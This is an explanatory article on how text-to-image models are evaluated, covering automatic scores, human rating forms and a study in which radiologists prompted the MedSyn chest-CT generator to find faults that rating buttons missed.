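# Evaluating text-to-image models with domain experts: how to find out what they want tested

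## Text-to-image models and the usual ways of testing them

A text-to-image model is a computer program that generates a new picture from a written description, called a prompt. Someone types "a blue cup and a green cell phone" and gets a picture back, usually a different one on each try. Some models generate a stack of pictures instead. For example, a CT scan is a series of cross-sections through the body, and a text-to-CT model generates the whole series from a sentence or two like those in a radiologist's report.

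General models, such as Stable Diffusion, learn from enormous collections of captioned pictures from the web, and people use them for anything from logos to landscapes. Single-field models learn from smaller and much narrower collections. For example, *MedSyn* (2023), which generates chest CT scans, learned from more than 9,000 scans and 200,000 radiology reports, according to TechTarget. Startsev, Ustyuzhanin and colleagues (2025) note in *Alchemist* that a general model typically loses some of its broader ability when it is tuned on one narrow kind of picture, such as anime.

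Developers test both kinds of model in much the same way. They compute a score automatically, or they ask people to rate the pictures.

### Automatic scores

CLIPScore measures how well a picture fits a text. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, devised it for a different job, which was judging captions that software had written for photographs. It relies on CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the web. CLIP turns an image into a list of 512 numbers and a text into another list of 512 numbers, and its training pushes the two lists to point in the same direction when image and text belong together. The score comes from the cosine of the angle between them:

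CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(text, image), 0)

The factor of 2.5 is only for convenience. Hessel and colleagues saw cosines between roughly 0 and 0.4, and multiplying by 2.5 stretches that range to roughly 0 to 1, so a cosine of 0.3 becomes a score of 0.75.

The procedure turns the whole picture, at 224 by 224 pixels in the version they used, into one list of numbers, and the whole prompt into another. No step checks for a particular object. *DEPICT* (Ramos, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as bag-of-words matching, in which the words that occur matter more than how they fit together. Such a score does not reliably distinguish "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" from "a lightbulb surrounding some plants".

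A learned preference score predicts which of two pictures people would pick. Wu, Hao and colleagues built HPSv2 (*Human Preference Score v2*, 2023) by training CLIP further on 798,090 choices that hired raters made between images generated from the same prompt. Each training example consists of a prompt, two images and a label for the one the rater preferred. The trained model scores any image, and a higher score means that people like those raters would be more likely to prefer it.

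A preference score combines everything that influenced the raters into one number. *Guidance Matters* (2026) points out that these scores favour bright pictures because people like colourful ones. A developer can therefore raise the score by increasing the guidance scale, a setting that makes a model follow the prompt more closely and also saturates the colours. It is hard to see what a preference for colourful pictures would mean for a grey chest scan.

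Question-answering scores check the picture against separate parts of the prompt. *What You See is What You Read?* (Yarom, Bitton and colleagues, 2023) presents one such score, VQ2. Given the prompt "two girls are sitting on some grass", software picks out phrases that could serve as answers, such as "some grass", and a language model writes a question for each, such as "What are the girls sitting on?" A second model answers the question from the prompt alone, and the software drops the question if this answer differs too much from the original phrase. Each remaining question and its answer become a yes-or-no question about the picture. A model that takes in both images and text computes the probability of "yes" for each, and the VQ2 score is the average of those probabilities. If three questions get 0.9, 0.95 and 0.2, the score is 0.68, and the 0.2 shows where the picture went wrong, which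 a single CLIPScore could not do.

Most newer scores follow this line and use a model judge, a model that scores images in place of people, for the whole procedure. They match human ratings much better than CLIPScore does. On GenAI-Bench, a collection of images with human ratings, Ramos and colleagues report a rank correlation with those ratings of 0.17 for CLIPScore and 0.72 for their own score, DEPICT. A correlation of 1 would mean that the score and the raters put the images in the same order. DEPICT also fixes a flaw in earlier question-answering scores, most of which treated "yes" as the right answer to every question. That fails for a prompt such as "a street without cars", where the right answer to "are there cars?" is no. DEPICT has the judge answer each question twice, once from the prompt and once from the picture, and rewards agreement. Accuracy on negated descriptions rose from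 19% to 88%.

In *DynEval*, Marjit, Baiju and colleagues (2026) trained a small judge model on a larger model's outputs, without any human ratings. The judge generates questions about the prompt and about visible defects. They used this approach to grade 36 text-to-image models.

Despite this progress, questions about a picture can still cover only what the prompt mentions, apart from general checks on visual quality.

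### Human ratings

Researchers still check these scores against human judgments. *DynT2I-Eval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical feedback form. A rater sees a prompt with two images, A and B, and chooses A, B or a tie. The rater judges one thing at a time: text alignment (whether the image shows what the prompt describes), perceptual quality (whether it is technically clean) or aesthetic quality (whether it is pleasing to look at).

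For text alignment, the rater also gets a checklist, usually of four to six visible facts drawn from the prompt, and an instruction to ignore style. One prompt describes a flower bed with a recycling bin to its left. The checklist for that prompt includes whether the bin has a blue circular lid and whether the word "recycle" is visible on the side.

Wang and colleagues rank 12 models using comparisons decided entirely by automatic evaluators. As a check, human raters labelled 450 pairs, choosing from the same three answers, and agreed with the evaluators on about 81% of them. Near-ties caused most of the disagreement.

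The form is largely a matter of convention. Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, surveyed 37 papers and found human ratings in only 20. Raters judged overall quality in 18 of those 20 and relevance to the prompt in 14. None of the papers reported how far the raters agreed with each other.

Otani and colleagues proposed a common form with two five-point questions, one about fidelity, meaning how much the picture looks like a real photograph, and one about alignment, meaning how well it matches the text. They followed convention in choosing these two criteria, on the view that they cover the essentials. Their more original finding was that replacing vague labels with specific ones raised agreement between raters, though it remained low. Measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0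 is what chance would produce, agreement rose from 0.18 to 0.39 on fidelity and from 0.07 to 0.26 on alignment.

Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) instead widened the list of aspects tested. *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (HEIM) compared 26 models on 12 aspects: alignment, quality, aesthetics, originality, reasoning, knowledge, bias, toxicity, fairness, robustness, multilinguality and efficiency. No model came first on all of them.

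An expert's concerns would seem to belong under "knowledge", which Lee and colleagues defined as knowledge "about the world or domains". But they tested it with prompts about famous people and places, such as the Sydney Opera House, and measured it with CLIPScore and crowd workers' ratings of how well the picture matched the description. A crowd worker who could not recognise the building had no good way to tell whether the model had drawn the right one.

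Both studies tested models that are now several generations old, and benchmarks have since started generating fresh prompts because developers can tune a model to a fixed list. Wang and colleagues tried 26 settings of one model and picked the setting that scored best on one set of prompts. On three new sets drawn from the same source, that setting ranked 22nd on average by the same score.

Researchers are also adapting rating forms to what is being rated. In *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation*, Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues (2026) had six raters score visual defects from 1 to 5, and the raters' agreement was 0.39. When the same raters painted over the defective regions, agreement rose to 0.82.

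The raters had a different problem with landmarks, artistic styles and named characters or products, where they answered "unsure" 63% of the time. Showing three reference pictures beside each image cut this to 2.5%, though agreement on the answers rose only from 0.47 to 0.57. All six raters had postgraduate degrees in computer vision or machine learning, but they knew too little about what the images showed.

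### Experts, stakeholders and audits

Researchers in this field use the word "expert" loosely. Wu and colleagues label their raters "Expert" in a table that compares datasets, but their text describes the same people as average annotators with no special training in art. Startsev and colleagues use "expert annotators" to mean professional assessors trained to compare pictures. Díaz and Smith (2024) reviewed 112 publications on machine-learning systems in *What Makes An Expert?* and found that researchers often leave expertise undefined and rarely look for it outside formal education and professional certification.

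In image testing, a domain expert is someone who knows the subject of the images through training, professional practice or lived experience. They do not need to know how the model works. A radiologist is an expert on chest scans, for example, and someone who has used a wheelchair for twenty years is an expert on pictures of wheelchair users.

A stakeholder is anyone who would use the model or be affected by its images, including many people who are not experts. For example, a patient has a stake in whether junior doctors learn from generated scans that contain mistakes, even if the patient could not find those mistakes. Díaz and Smith count domain experts as one group of stakeholders among several, and they stress that experts bring their own values as well as facts.

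An audit is a deliberate test of what a model does, fails to do or does harmfully, with the findings recorded so that someone can act on them. For example, an auditor might record that a model prompted for a scan with contrast dye generated one without it, and file this with the prompt and the images. A developer can then fix the problem or warn users about it. A leaderboard rank has too little detail to count as a finding of this kind.

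### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People evaluating a text-to-image model may ask whether an image is good, whether it matches the prompt, or whether the model can do what a particular person needs. They move from one question to another without noticing, partly because a single impressive picture seems to answer all three.

Even on ordinary prompts, a model can rank high for how its images look and low for how well they match the prompt. In the ranking by Wang and colleagues, SDXL-Base-1.0 comes second of 12 models on aesthetic quality but last on text alignment. A model's rank can also differ between two measures of how its images look. Z-Image-Turbo comes first on perceptual quality and last on aesthetic quality.

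Tests of medical models show the same split. For *RoentGen* (2022), a model that generates chest X-rays, two radiologists compared real and generated images on a scale where 2 meant that the real one was much more realistic. Their average scores were 1.67 and 1.81, so they seldom mistook generated images for real ones. Yet when they rated how well the generated images matched their prompts, they found that the images on average showed what was described, though most had something missing or wrong.

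It is also hard to judge whether an image matches its description. For *MedSyn2* (2026), a newer model for chest CT, two radiologists marked scans as a match, a partial match or no match for a named finding. For consolidation, an area of lung where fluid or other material has replaced the air, one radiologist gave a full match to 3 of 15 generated scans and only 10 of 15 real ones. The other gave a full match to none of the generated scans and 4 of the real ones. A low mark for a generated scan is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the same radiologist marks real scans.

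The question about need concerns a model and a task, so it can't be answered by looking at a single picture. For example, a radiology lecturer might want two scans of what looks like the same patient, one with a small nodule and one without, so that students can learn to spot the difference. Each scan might look real and match its prompt, but the pair is still useless if the rest of the anatomy also differs between them.

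*One, No One and One Hundred Thousand CTs* (2026) offers some evidence of this gap. It tests whether text-to-CT models respond properly to edits of a finding, and reports that the most credible generators are not the most controllable and that published scores don't capture the difference. It covers only two findings in one chest dataset, and it used automatic evaluators, so no radiologist read the scans.

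Pictures that would lose every comparison on a rating form may still work well for an illustrator who wants rough ideas for a layout. Only someone who has the task can say what it requires, and the most direct way to find out is to let that person write the prompts. Medical students, trainees and radiologists did this with a text-to-CT model in *A Human-Centered Approach to Identifying Promises, Risks, & Challenges* (2025).

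## A worked case: radiologists test a model that generates chest CT scans

In *A Human-Centered Approach to Identifying Promises, Risks, & Challenges*, published in October 2025, Katelyn Morrison and colleagues wanted to find out what people in radiology would do with a text-to-CT model and what would go wrong. The fourteen participants were eight radiologists, four trainees and two medical students. Seven people gave short interviews about ready-made scans, and nine wrote their own prompts in longer sessions. Two of the radiologists did both.

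### The model and its good marks

The participants used *MedSyn*, a model trained on scans and reports from 7,728 patients of the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center. It first turns the prompt into a coarse scan of 64 × 64 × 64 voxels (three-dimensional pixels), then enlarges the scan to 256 × 256 × 256.

Only the first step uses the text, which saves memory but limits what a prompt can control. A voxel in the coarse scan is roughly 4 millimetres wide, so a 2-centimetre nodule spans about five voxels, and a hairline fracture is narrower than one. The developers acknowledge that the model is good at large changes but will probably fail at subtle ones. The university's publicity gave a more optimistic account. Stanton's *BU-led interdisciplinary research team is developing the first anatomy-aware GenAI model* quotes one of the developers as saying that MedSyn can work in detail "even when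 presented with small, hard-to-see anatomical details".

MedSyn had already done well in tests with radiologists. In its developers' survey, ten radiologists looked at six scans, five generated and one real, without knowing that AI had produced any of them. For each scan they picked the most prominent finding from a short list: consolidation, pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), an enlarged heart, no abnormality, or something else. All ten recognised the generated consolidation, and eight or nine were right about each of the other generated scans. In a separate task they ranked scans by how well the airways looked. Real scans had an average rank of 1.6 and MedSyn's had 2.28, but the difference was not statistically significant.

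The developers had chosen every finding in that survey, and effusions and enlarged hearts are the kind of large change that MedSyn generates best. The survey therefore didn't test how the model would handle other findings a radiologist might ask for.

### Seven minutes with ready-made scans

Morrison and colleagues first interviewed six radiologists and one senior trainee, who had all just rated MedSyn's scans for its developers without seeing the prompts. The interviewers told them that a model had generated the scans and asked where in their work such a model might be useful. The interviews lasted 6.8 minutes on average.

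Several people struggled to answer. Four of the seven first described uses for other kinds of AI, such as software that writes text or classifies images. One radiologist, who had never seen an AI-generated image before, said "honestly no ideas yet". The short interviews may have contributed to this as much as the ready-made scans did, since few people could think of uses for an unfamiliar tool in seven minutes.

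The radiologists said that when a case puzzles them, they currently look for similar images on Google, on Radiopaedia (a site where radiologists share cases) or in StatDx (a reference work that hospitals pay for). They often can't find images with the combination of findings they need, and the senior trainee said that some rare diseases have only textbook descriptions.

Morrison and colleagues used these interviews to shape the next phase. They put the model inside a medical image viewer, where users could compare a generated scan with a real one, and let people try the model before discussing its uses in depth. They also recruited medical students and junior trainees, whom they had not at first considered stakeholders.

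### The prompting sessions

Nine people, labeled R1 to R9, took part in the sessions. R3 and R5 were radiologists with more than 20 years of experience, and R1 and R4 were radiologists with five to ten. R2, R6 and R9 were trainees with one year of experience. R7 was a fourth-year medical student and R8 a third-year. They came from three institutions, through the research team's clinical contacts, and were paid. Each session was a video call of about 46 minutes.

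Participants saw a real patient's scan next to the generated one, with the usual tools for adjusting contrast and adding notes. They could write prompts in a box beside the scans and rate each generated scan with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Each scan took three to four minutes to generate, so there was time for only a few.

The sessions had four parts:

- **Introduction.** Participants described their training and how they learn to recognise diseases on CT scans.
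- **Pre-probe.** The interviewer asked whether they had used text-to-image models. Those who had not saw a ChatGPT conversation with generated pictures of a heart and a chest scan. Everyone was then asked to suggest uses, before watching an animation about the model and a video about the viewer.
- **Probe.** Participants wrote prompts, and explained what they were testing and what they thought of the result. The interviewer set some goals, such as describing the real patient's scan in a prompt and comparing the two, or learning to tell a disease from others that look similar. Participants also generated something of their own choice.
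- **Post-probe.** They discussed what could go wrong if people used generated scans in real work.

The last three parts follow *Hello AI* (2019), in which Cai, Winter and colleagues interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a model's predictions about prostate cancer. Interviewing at all three points lets researchers learn what people expect of a system and how seeing its output changes their views. The pathologists wanted to know the model's general strengths and limits from the start, as they would with a colleague they asked for a second opinion.

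Morrison and colleagues analysed the sessions using affinity diagramming, which sorts quotations into groups by theme. They checked the transcripts against the recordings and pulled out quotations. Several researchers each grouped the quotations independently, then agreed on the final groups through discussion. This method produces a list of themes and a count of the people who raised each one, but it does not measure how often the model fails.

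After trying the model, all nine participants named at least one use for it. R3 imagined typing in a list of obscure diseases and coming back an hour later to find example scans for a lecture. R2 wanted reference scans of five dangerous injuries to consult when a trauma patient arrives. R6 pointed out that a trainee may read more than 200 scans before seeing one that shows a particular disease, and that a model could supply examples on request.

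These uses have different requirements. A lecture example has to show the right disease and preferably no others. A reference scan for the trauma room has to be available before the patient is ready, because nobody there can wait three minutes for it.

### What they asked for and what they got

The study's appendix lists 20 prompts, with participants' comments on most of them. The prompts and comments show that participants tested the model in ways its developers had not.

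**R3 tested rarity first and then contrast.** R3's first prompt asked for a normal chest with a bilateral inferior vena cava, a doubling of the large vein that returns blood from the lower body. R3 reasoned that the model would have learned all the words but had probably never been trained on the combination, especially if its training set had fewer than 10,000 scans. This was a good guess, since the training set covered 7,728 patients. The model generated an essentially normal chest.

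R3 remarked that they should have asked for contrast, so their next prompt was "necrotizing pneumonia on contrast-enhanced CT". In this disease, part of the infected lung dies. Contrast dye, given to the patient before the scan, brightens blood vessels and tissue with a good blood supply, so dead tissue stands out. The model generated a scan without contrast because its training data contained no contrast-enhanced scans. R3 could still see an area of pneumonia containing dead tissue, and thought it was a better example of the disease than one they had seen earlier.

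R5 refined the description step by step. R5 looked at the real patient's scan and described it as a consolidation on the right with a mild effusion. The generated scan was close, but the consolidation was too small. R5 changed the description to a "huge" consolidation with a moderate effusion, and the next scan looked almost the same as the real one.

R5 then tested the model's accuracy with a finding whose appearance they knew well, an irregular lesion with spiky edges at the top of the right lung. The model generated a very small lesion. When R5 asked again, specifying a size of 3 centimetres and a more exact position, the model did not generate the lesion. Refining the prompt had worked for a large finding but not for this small one, which fits the developers' warning.

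**R7 asked for two findings at once.** They were an aortic dissection, a tear that lets blood run inside the wall of the body's main artery, and a 2-centimetre nodule found by chance. Real patients often have a second, unrelated problem, and R7 wanted to see whether the model could generate both. R7 thought the dissection might be there, along the back wall of the artery, but the resolution made it hard to tell. The appendix records no comment on the nodule.

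Resolution was probably only part of the problem. MedSyn could not generate contrast-enhanced scans, which doctors normally use to diagnose a dissection because the dye shows the false channel in the artery wall.

R7 also asked "am I seeing what I want to see?" The study's main text connects this remark with the dissection, while the appendix places it with R7's previous scan, which showed a large effusion on the right and something less clear on the left. The worry applies to both scans, because R7 had written the prompts and so knew what to look for.

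Other participants found plain mismatches between prompt and scan. R4 described a typical chest injury, with broken ribs, bleeding around the lung, a bruised lung and a small pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). The fluid and the bruising appeared as R4 expected, but the bones were poorly rendered and the pneumothorax was missing. For another scan, R4 asked for an eroded rib and got what looked more like a broken shoulder blade. R3 complained that the model had "thrown all sorts of pathology onto this patient", including cancer that had spread to the bones.

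Less experienced participants sometimes blamed themselves. R9 asked for a pneumothorax, could not find it, and said "Maybe I'm a bad radiologist." R8 asked for an aneurysm of the abdominal aorta and attributed the disappointing result to a badly written prompt. But a chest scan covers only the top of the abdomen, so most of the abdominal aorta lies outside the image.

R6 had described the real patient's effusion as "small", and the model generated a very small one. R6 concluded that "mild" might have been the better word, and thought a model could make such terms more objective. But R6 was treating the generated scan as a standard when nobody had checked it. A model learns what "small" means from the reports in its training data, and R1 and R6 both pointed out that radiologists use such words inconsistently.

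### What they wanted to audit

Morrison and colleagues sorted the problems into six groups and listed who had raised each one. Broken down by experience, their counts are as follows:

| Problem | Radiologists (of 4) | Trainees (of 3) | Students (of 2) | Total (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution too low | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Confirmation bias, or learning something false | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Long wait, or less information than reference sites give | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
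| No contrast-enhanced scans | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Findings missing or invented | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Trainees seeing too many generated scans | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The row on confirmation bias includes both people who warned of it, such as R7, and people who showed signs of it, such as R2, who pointed to a region of a scan and said "Maybe this is what they wanted". Neither student remarked on missing or invented findings, although students are among the people who would learn from the scans.

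Morrison and colleagues' central finding was that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons did not address what participants wanted to audit. Participants wanted to know whether the model could generate contrast-enhanced scans, whether the resolution was good enough, and whether the scans misrepresented the findings in the prompt.

R3's pneumonia scan, for example, lacked the contrast R3 had asked for but showed the disease well. A thumbs-up would not have recorded the missing contrast, and a thumbs-down would have suggested that the whole scan was bad. R3 gave both judgments aloud and explained them.

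Here too, a realistic appearance was not a reliable sign that a scan was useful. R7 said they would not have known that a scan was generated, and R5 said much the same. But a convincing scan with an extra disease could teach a student the wrong thing. It may do more harm than an unconvincing one, because the student has less reason to doubt it. R9 described this problem for learners, who can't tell whether the mistake is theirs or the software's.

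R3 made the converse point: "It's not necessary to fool me into thinking it's a real CT." For teaching, R3 only needed an example good enough to help someone recognise the same disease on a real scan. A slightly blurred scan with the right disease in the right place would be good enough, though it would score lower on realism. The acceptable amount of blur depends on the finding, since blur matters little for a large effusion but a great deal for a thin tear in an artery wall.

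Researchers working on other kinds of medical images have found similar gaps. Kahaki, Webber and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration note in *Beyond Fidelity* (2026) that a generated medical image can look realistic or score well and still contain an anatomically implausible structure.

*Dense Temporal Contrast Synthesis via Conditioned Latent Transport* (2026) quantifies the possible harm. Four radiologists compared real contrast-enhanced MRI scans with synthetic versions for 40 cases. Their descriptions of the real and synthetic images agreed about 70% of the time. In 30% of assessments, they judged that relying on the synthetic image would lead to a major change in the patient's care. This is stronger evidence than the remarks of R3 or R7 because the radiologists could compare each synthetic image with a real one. But it concerns a different task from MedSyn's and a more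 demanding use than teaching.

### How far the finding can be trusted

The researchers drew their conclusion about the buttons from what they observed in nine interviews. They did not set out to compare feedback forms with prompting, and they do not report how often anyone pressed a button. The radiologists also had little reason to press a thumbs-down, because they were already talking to an interviewer about the scans. A fair comparison would have given similar radiologists the same model, with only a form for some and a prompt box for others, and counted the faults each group reported.

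The closest thing to a comparison is the developers' earlier survey. The model got high marks in the survey, where the developers chose the findings, but had problems in the sessions, where the participants chose them. The two exercises also differed in several other ways. For example, the participants in the sessions knew that the scans were generated, and they were talking to someone who wanted to hear about problems. The participants do seem to have tested things that the survey left out. But they may not have needed to write prompts to do so, since a longer survey, drawn up with a radiologist's help, might also have covered contrast and small lesions.

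Nobody scored the scans for accuracy either. When R7 thought they saw a dissection, no second radiologist checked whether it was there. R9 could not find the pneumothorax, which might have been missing or just too small to notice. The study therefore gives good evidence of what worried the participants, but weak evidence of how often the model made mistakes.

The counts also need care, because each participant wrote different prompts and could find only the faults those prompts exposed. Three of the nine noticed the lack of contrast because they had asked for it or had described something they expected to see with it. R8, who began by asking for a normal chest, had no reason to mention it. The count is therefore a poor guide to how many radiologists would care about contrast.

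Morrison and colleagues point out that no participant raised demographic bias. The model may still have been biased, because bias is a pattern across many images, such as a disease appearing mostly in men, and nobody could see such a pattern in two to four scans. The interviewers had also directed attention towards diseases, and the participants were there as medical experts rather than as members of a group that the model might misrepresent. R9, who had trouble controlling the severity of a finding, came closest to raising bias by wondering whether the training data came mostly from outpatients.

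Finally, five of the study's ten authors had also worked on MedSyn, and they found participants through their clinical contacts. Both facts might have led participants to judge the model more favorably, so their enthusiasm for its possible uses deserves more caution than their complaints.

### Medical image generation since MedSyn

MedSyn appeared in a journal in 2024, and newer models have surpassed it. The biggest improvement is in resolution, one of the two most common complaints. *Text2CT* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) generates scans of 512 × 512 × 192 voxels, three times as many as MedSyn. Guo, Zhao and colleagues also point to grid-like artefacts in MedSyn's scans, which they attribute to the enlargement step.

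Guo and colleagues also argue that earlier models, including MedSyn, work only with text in a fixed format, so they trained their own on radiology reports that a language model had rewritten in many styles and levels of detail. In the sessions, some participants typed only a few words, such as R2's "lung cancer", while MedSyn had learned from sections of full reports. Some of its failures may have come from the wording of the prompts rather than from an inability to draw the finding.

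*MedSyn2*, whose team includes some of the same researchers, generates scans with more than five times as many voxels as the original model. It accepts an outline of a finding, called a mask, along with the text. Its developers argue that text alone cannot specify the exact size, shape and position of an abnormality. R5 had this problem with the 3-centimetre lesion. *Foundation VAEs for 3D CT Reconstruction, Augmentation, and Generation* (2026) takes a similar approach, using masks for both the organs and the disease.

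Masks seem to help with small findings. Two radiologists checked MedSyn2 scans generated from both reports and masks. One rated 8 of 15 generated nodules a full match and the other rated 10, while each rated 8 of 15 real nodules a full match. But a lecturer who wants to type the name of a disease and get a scan back would have to supply the mask, either by drawing an outline or by taking one from a real patient.

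Missing and invented findings remain a problem. In the editing tests of *One, No One and One Hundred Thousand CTs*, the two generators with the most credible scans barely changed their output when an effusion was added to the prompt. In an example from the original MedSyn, the requested effusion appeared, but the heart also grew, even though the report described it as normal. A student comparing the two scans might think the fluid had enlarged the heart.

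There is less progress on contrast. Most recent text-to-CT models, including MedSyn2, were trained on CT-RATE, a large public collection of chest scans taken without contrast. Their training data therefore has the same gap that R3 ran into.

*PHASOR* (2026), a separate project, presents a model that generates a contrast-enhanced version of an ordinary CT scan. This is difficult because the dye may change brightness by only 20 to 100 Hounsfield units, the scale on which CT measures density, while MedSyn's training scans covered a range of more than 1,600. PHASOR needs an existing scan to start from, so it could not on its own have generated the scan R3 asked for.

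Most work on generating CT scans from text still concerns the chest. *Evidence-Based Text-Conditioned 3D CT Synthesis for Ovarian Cancer* (2026) notes that earlier methods were developed and tested only on chest scans and don't carry over to cancers of the abdomen and pelvis. One reason is that few collections of abdominal and pelvic scans come with reports.

General-purpose models have meanwhile become good enough to be useful in some medical research. The 2025 sessions used a chest scan from ChatGPT only to explain what image generation was. Peng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?*, used Google's Nano Banana to make chest X-rays, CT images, photographs of the retina and ultrasound images. Software they trained only on the generated X-rays recognised pneumonia in real ones nearly as well as software trained on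 real X-rays. On one of two test sets, the scores were 0.877 and 0.908 respectively, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The raw images often had faults that a clinician would notice, such as watermarks and unusual framing. Clinicians rated the images for plausibility from 1 to 5 and guided corrections to some of the poor ones. After these edits, the average rating of low-quality CT images rose from 3.1 to 4.3.

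## Why rating forms miss what experts want to test

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in the CT study were about the simplest possible rating form. A longer form could have asked about contrast dye, but someone would have had to think of that question beforehand, and forms also have problems that better questions can't fix.

### Someone else has chosen the questions

Raters can only answer the questions on the form, and most forms draw on a few general ones. *Generative AI for Visualizing Highway Construction Hazards* (2026) describes 750 images generated from 75 reports of workplace accidents. In the last phase of evaluation, reviewers scored images on realism and match to the text, the two questions that Otani and colleagues proposed. A safety trainer might also want to know whether a new worker could spot the hazard in the picture, which neither score would measure.

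Sometimes the instructions deliberately keep an expert's main concern out of a score. *KnowVis* (2026), a test of whether models draw real-world facts correctly, has raters score image quality, aesthetics and overall satisfaction. Under its instructions, raters lower the quality score for visual defects, such as blurring, but not for a factual error alone. Separating the two kinds of fault is reasonable, but it means that a drawing of the heart with the vessels in the wrong places can get full marks for quality.

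Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, looked at what people judge when nobody gives them the questions. They held workshops with 37 people in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India, who wrote prompts about their own cultures and said whether each result was a good representation. The researchers purposely left "good" undefined. They sorted the answers into five kinds of judgment:

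- **Incorrectness:** a known object looks wrong, such as the Lotus Tower in Sri Lanka.
- **Missingness:** things that people expect to see are absent.
- **Specificity:** the picture shows a neighbouring culture or a generic version, such as a sari from the wrong region.
- **Coherence:** the parts don't belong together, such as people boating at a Sikh temple.
- **Connotation:** the picture suggests something unwelcome, such as a country where every man has a beard.

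Only incorrectness is close to what existing tests measure. A rater from elsewhere might see a temple, water and a few boats, and mark the picture as a perfect match.

### Every image passes and the model still fails

A form produces a score for an image, but experts often want to know whether the model can draw something at all. Suppose that a model can draw only male cardinals. The males of this North American bird are bright red and the females are mostly brown. Four invented ratings might look like this:

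| Prompt | Looks real (1–5) | Matches the prompt (1–5) | What the picture shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cardinal on a snowy branch | 5 | 5 | Red male |
| A cardinal at a bird feeder | 5 | 5 | Red male |
| A cardinal singing | 4 | 5 | Red male |
| Two cardinals on a fence | 4 | 5 | Two red males |
| **Average** | **4.5** | **5** | |

Every rating in the table is fair, because none of the prompts mentioned the bird's sex and a red cardinal is a correct response to each. But the model doesn't meet the needs of a field guide editor, who needs pictures of both sexes. Adding a question about plumage to the form wouldn't reveal this, because the plumage is right in every picture. The editor could find out with a single prompt, "a female cardinal".

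South Asian participants in *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023) used image models similarly. They wanted to see whether a model could generate their cultures' artefacts, history and practices, and weren't looking for complete accuracy in each image. One regional celebration, Rajwadi Holi, did not render at all.

Some gaps can also be seen only across a set of pictures. A Sri Lankan participant in Qadri and colleagues' workshops noticed that none of the images had a beach, although "we are an island". No single picture was wrong, since a picture of Sri Lanka doesn't need a beach. A form could handle this by including the whole set and a question about what is missing. That would work for the cardinals too, if the raters knew the species. But it would not reveal that the model can't draw a particular subject if no prompt in the set called for it.

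### The score leaves out what the person was testing

In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) watched 11 people test Stable Diffusion for harmful biases. One typed "An African man and his car" and suspected from the results that the model was biased in the objects it showed with different people. To check, this person tried the prompt with "in the U.S." added, and then with "in Africa".

Anything this person learned came from comparing the three sets of pictures. If a form had asked for scores for each set, it might have recorded three fours for realism and three fives for matching the prompt. A developer reading those scores would not know that the prompts belonged together or what the person suspected. A low score for R3's scan of a doubled vein would also not have explained why R3 asked for something so rare.

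Adding a comment box to a rating form captures some of what the ratings miss. In *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), 637 people rated how harmful 1,000 generated images were and could explain their answers in comments. They left 5,372 comments, about one for every six ratings. Because other people had written all the prompts, the raters could explain their reactions to the images but not why someone had tried those prompts.

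### The average hides people and purposes

Dutta, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Subjectivity through the Lens of Motivational Context in Model-Generated Image Satisfaction*, had nine people rate images from 1 to 4 for a stated use. The uses were a phone background, a slide in a presentation and a graphic on a T-shirt. One picture of a hedgehog got these ratings:

| Purpose | Ratings | Average |
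|---|---|---|
| Phone background | 1, 3, 2 | 2.0 |
| Presentation | 3, 2, 4 | 3.0 |
| T-shirt | 4, 3, 3 | 3.3 |
| All nine ratings | | 2.8 |

The overall average makes the picture look middling, though it suits a T-shirt well and a phone background poorly. However, a different group of three people rated each image for each purpose, so some of that gap may come from the raters' own tastes. Even people rating for the same purpose didn't agree closely, with agreement ranging from 0.35 for phone backgrounds to 0.45 for T-shirts, where 1 is perfect agreement.

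To compare groups of people, Rastogi and colleagues recruited similar numbers of raters from 30 groups, defined by gender, age and ethnicity, and collected 20 to 30 or more ratings of each image. Overall agreement was only 0.24. This probably overstates the disagreement on ordinary images, because the researchers favoured images on which trained safety raters had already disagreed.

The differences between broad groups were modest. If a woman and a man rated the same image, the woman would give the higher harm score with a probability of about 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. For a Black and a white rater, the probability was 0.57. Some narrower groups had a more distinct view, which a single average would hide. For example, Black raters aged 18 to 27 agreed with each other about 1.4 times as much as they agreed with everyone else.

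Averaging is the easiest of these problems to fix. A developer can record who gave each rating and for what purpose, and report the results separately.

### Would a longer form help?

Adding questions to a form that has too few requires knowing what to ask about. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) ran into this difficulty when it tested whether detailed ratings are better than an overall score for training a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an image. Developers use reward models to steer image models towards pictures with high scores. The study's image generators are now well out of date, but the difficulty of choosing questions does not depend on how good the pictures are.

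**Experiment 1** used the ratings that Dutta and colleagues had collected. There were about 5,000 images with nine raters each, and Collins and colleagues averaged the nine ratings into one score, which merged the three purposes. They then trained two kinds of reward model to predict that score:

- The direct model went straight from the image and prompt to the overall score.
- The attribute models first predicted up to 12 attributes, then combined them in a weighted sum. Eight attributes described the picture: distorted, photorealistic, bright, captivating, chaotic, visually compelling, disturbing and funny. The other four covered whether the picture matched the objects, descriptions, actions and relations in the prompt.

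The attribute labels came from automatic methods, not people. PaLI, a model that answers questions about images, labelled the eight picture attributes by answering questions such as "is the image distorted?" VQ2, the automatic question-answering score, provided the labels for the other four.

The direct model predicted people's scores on new images better than the attribute models did. It also cost less, because each attribute requires another paid label.

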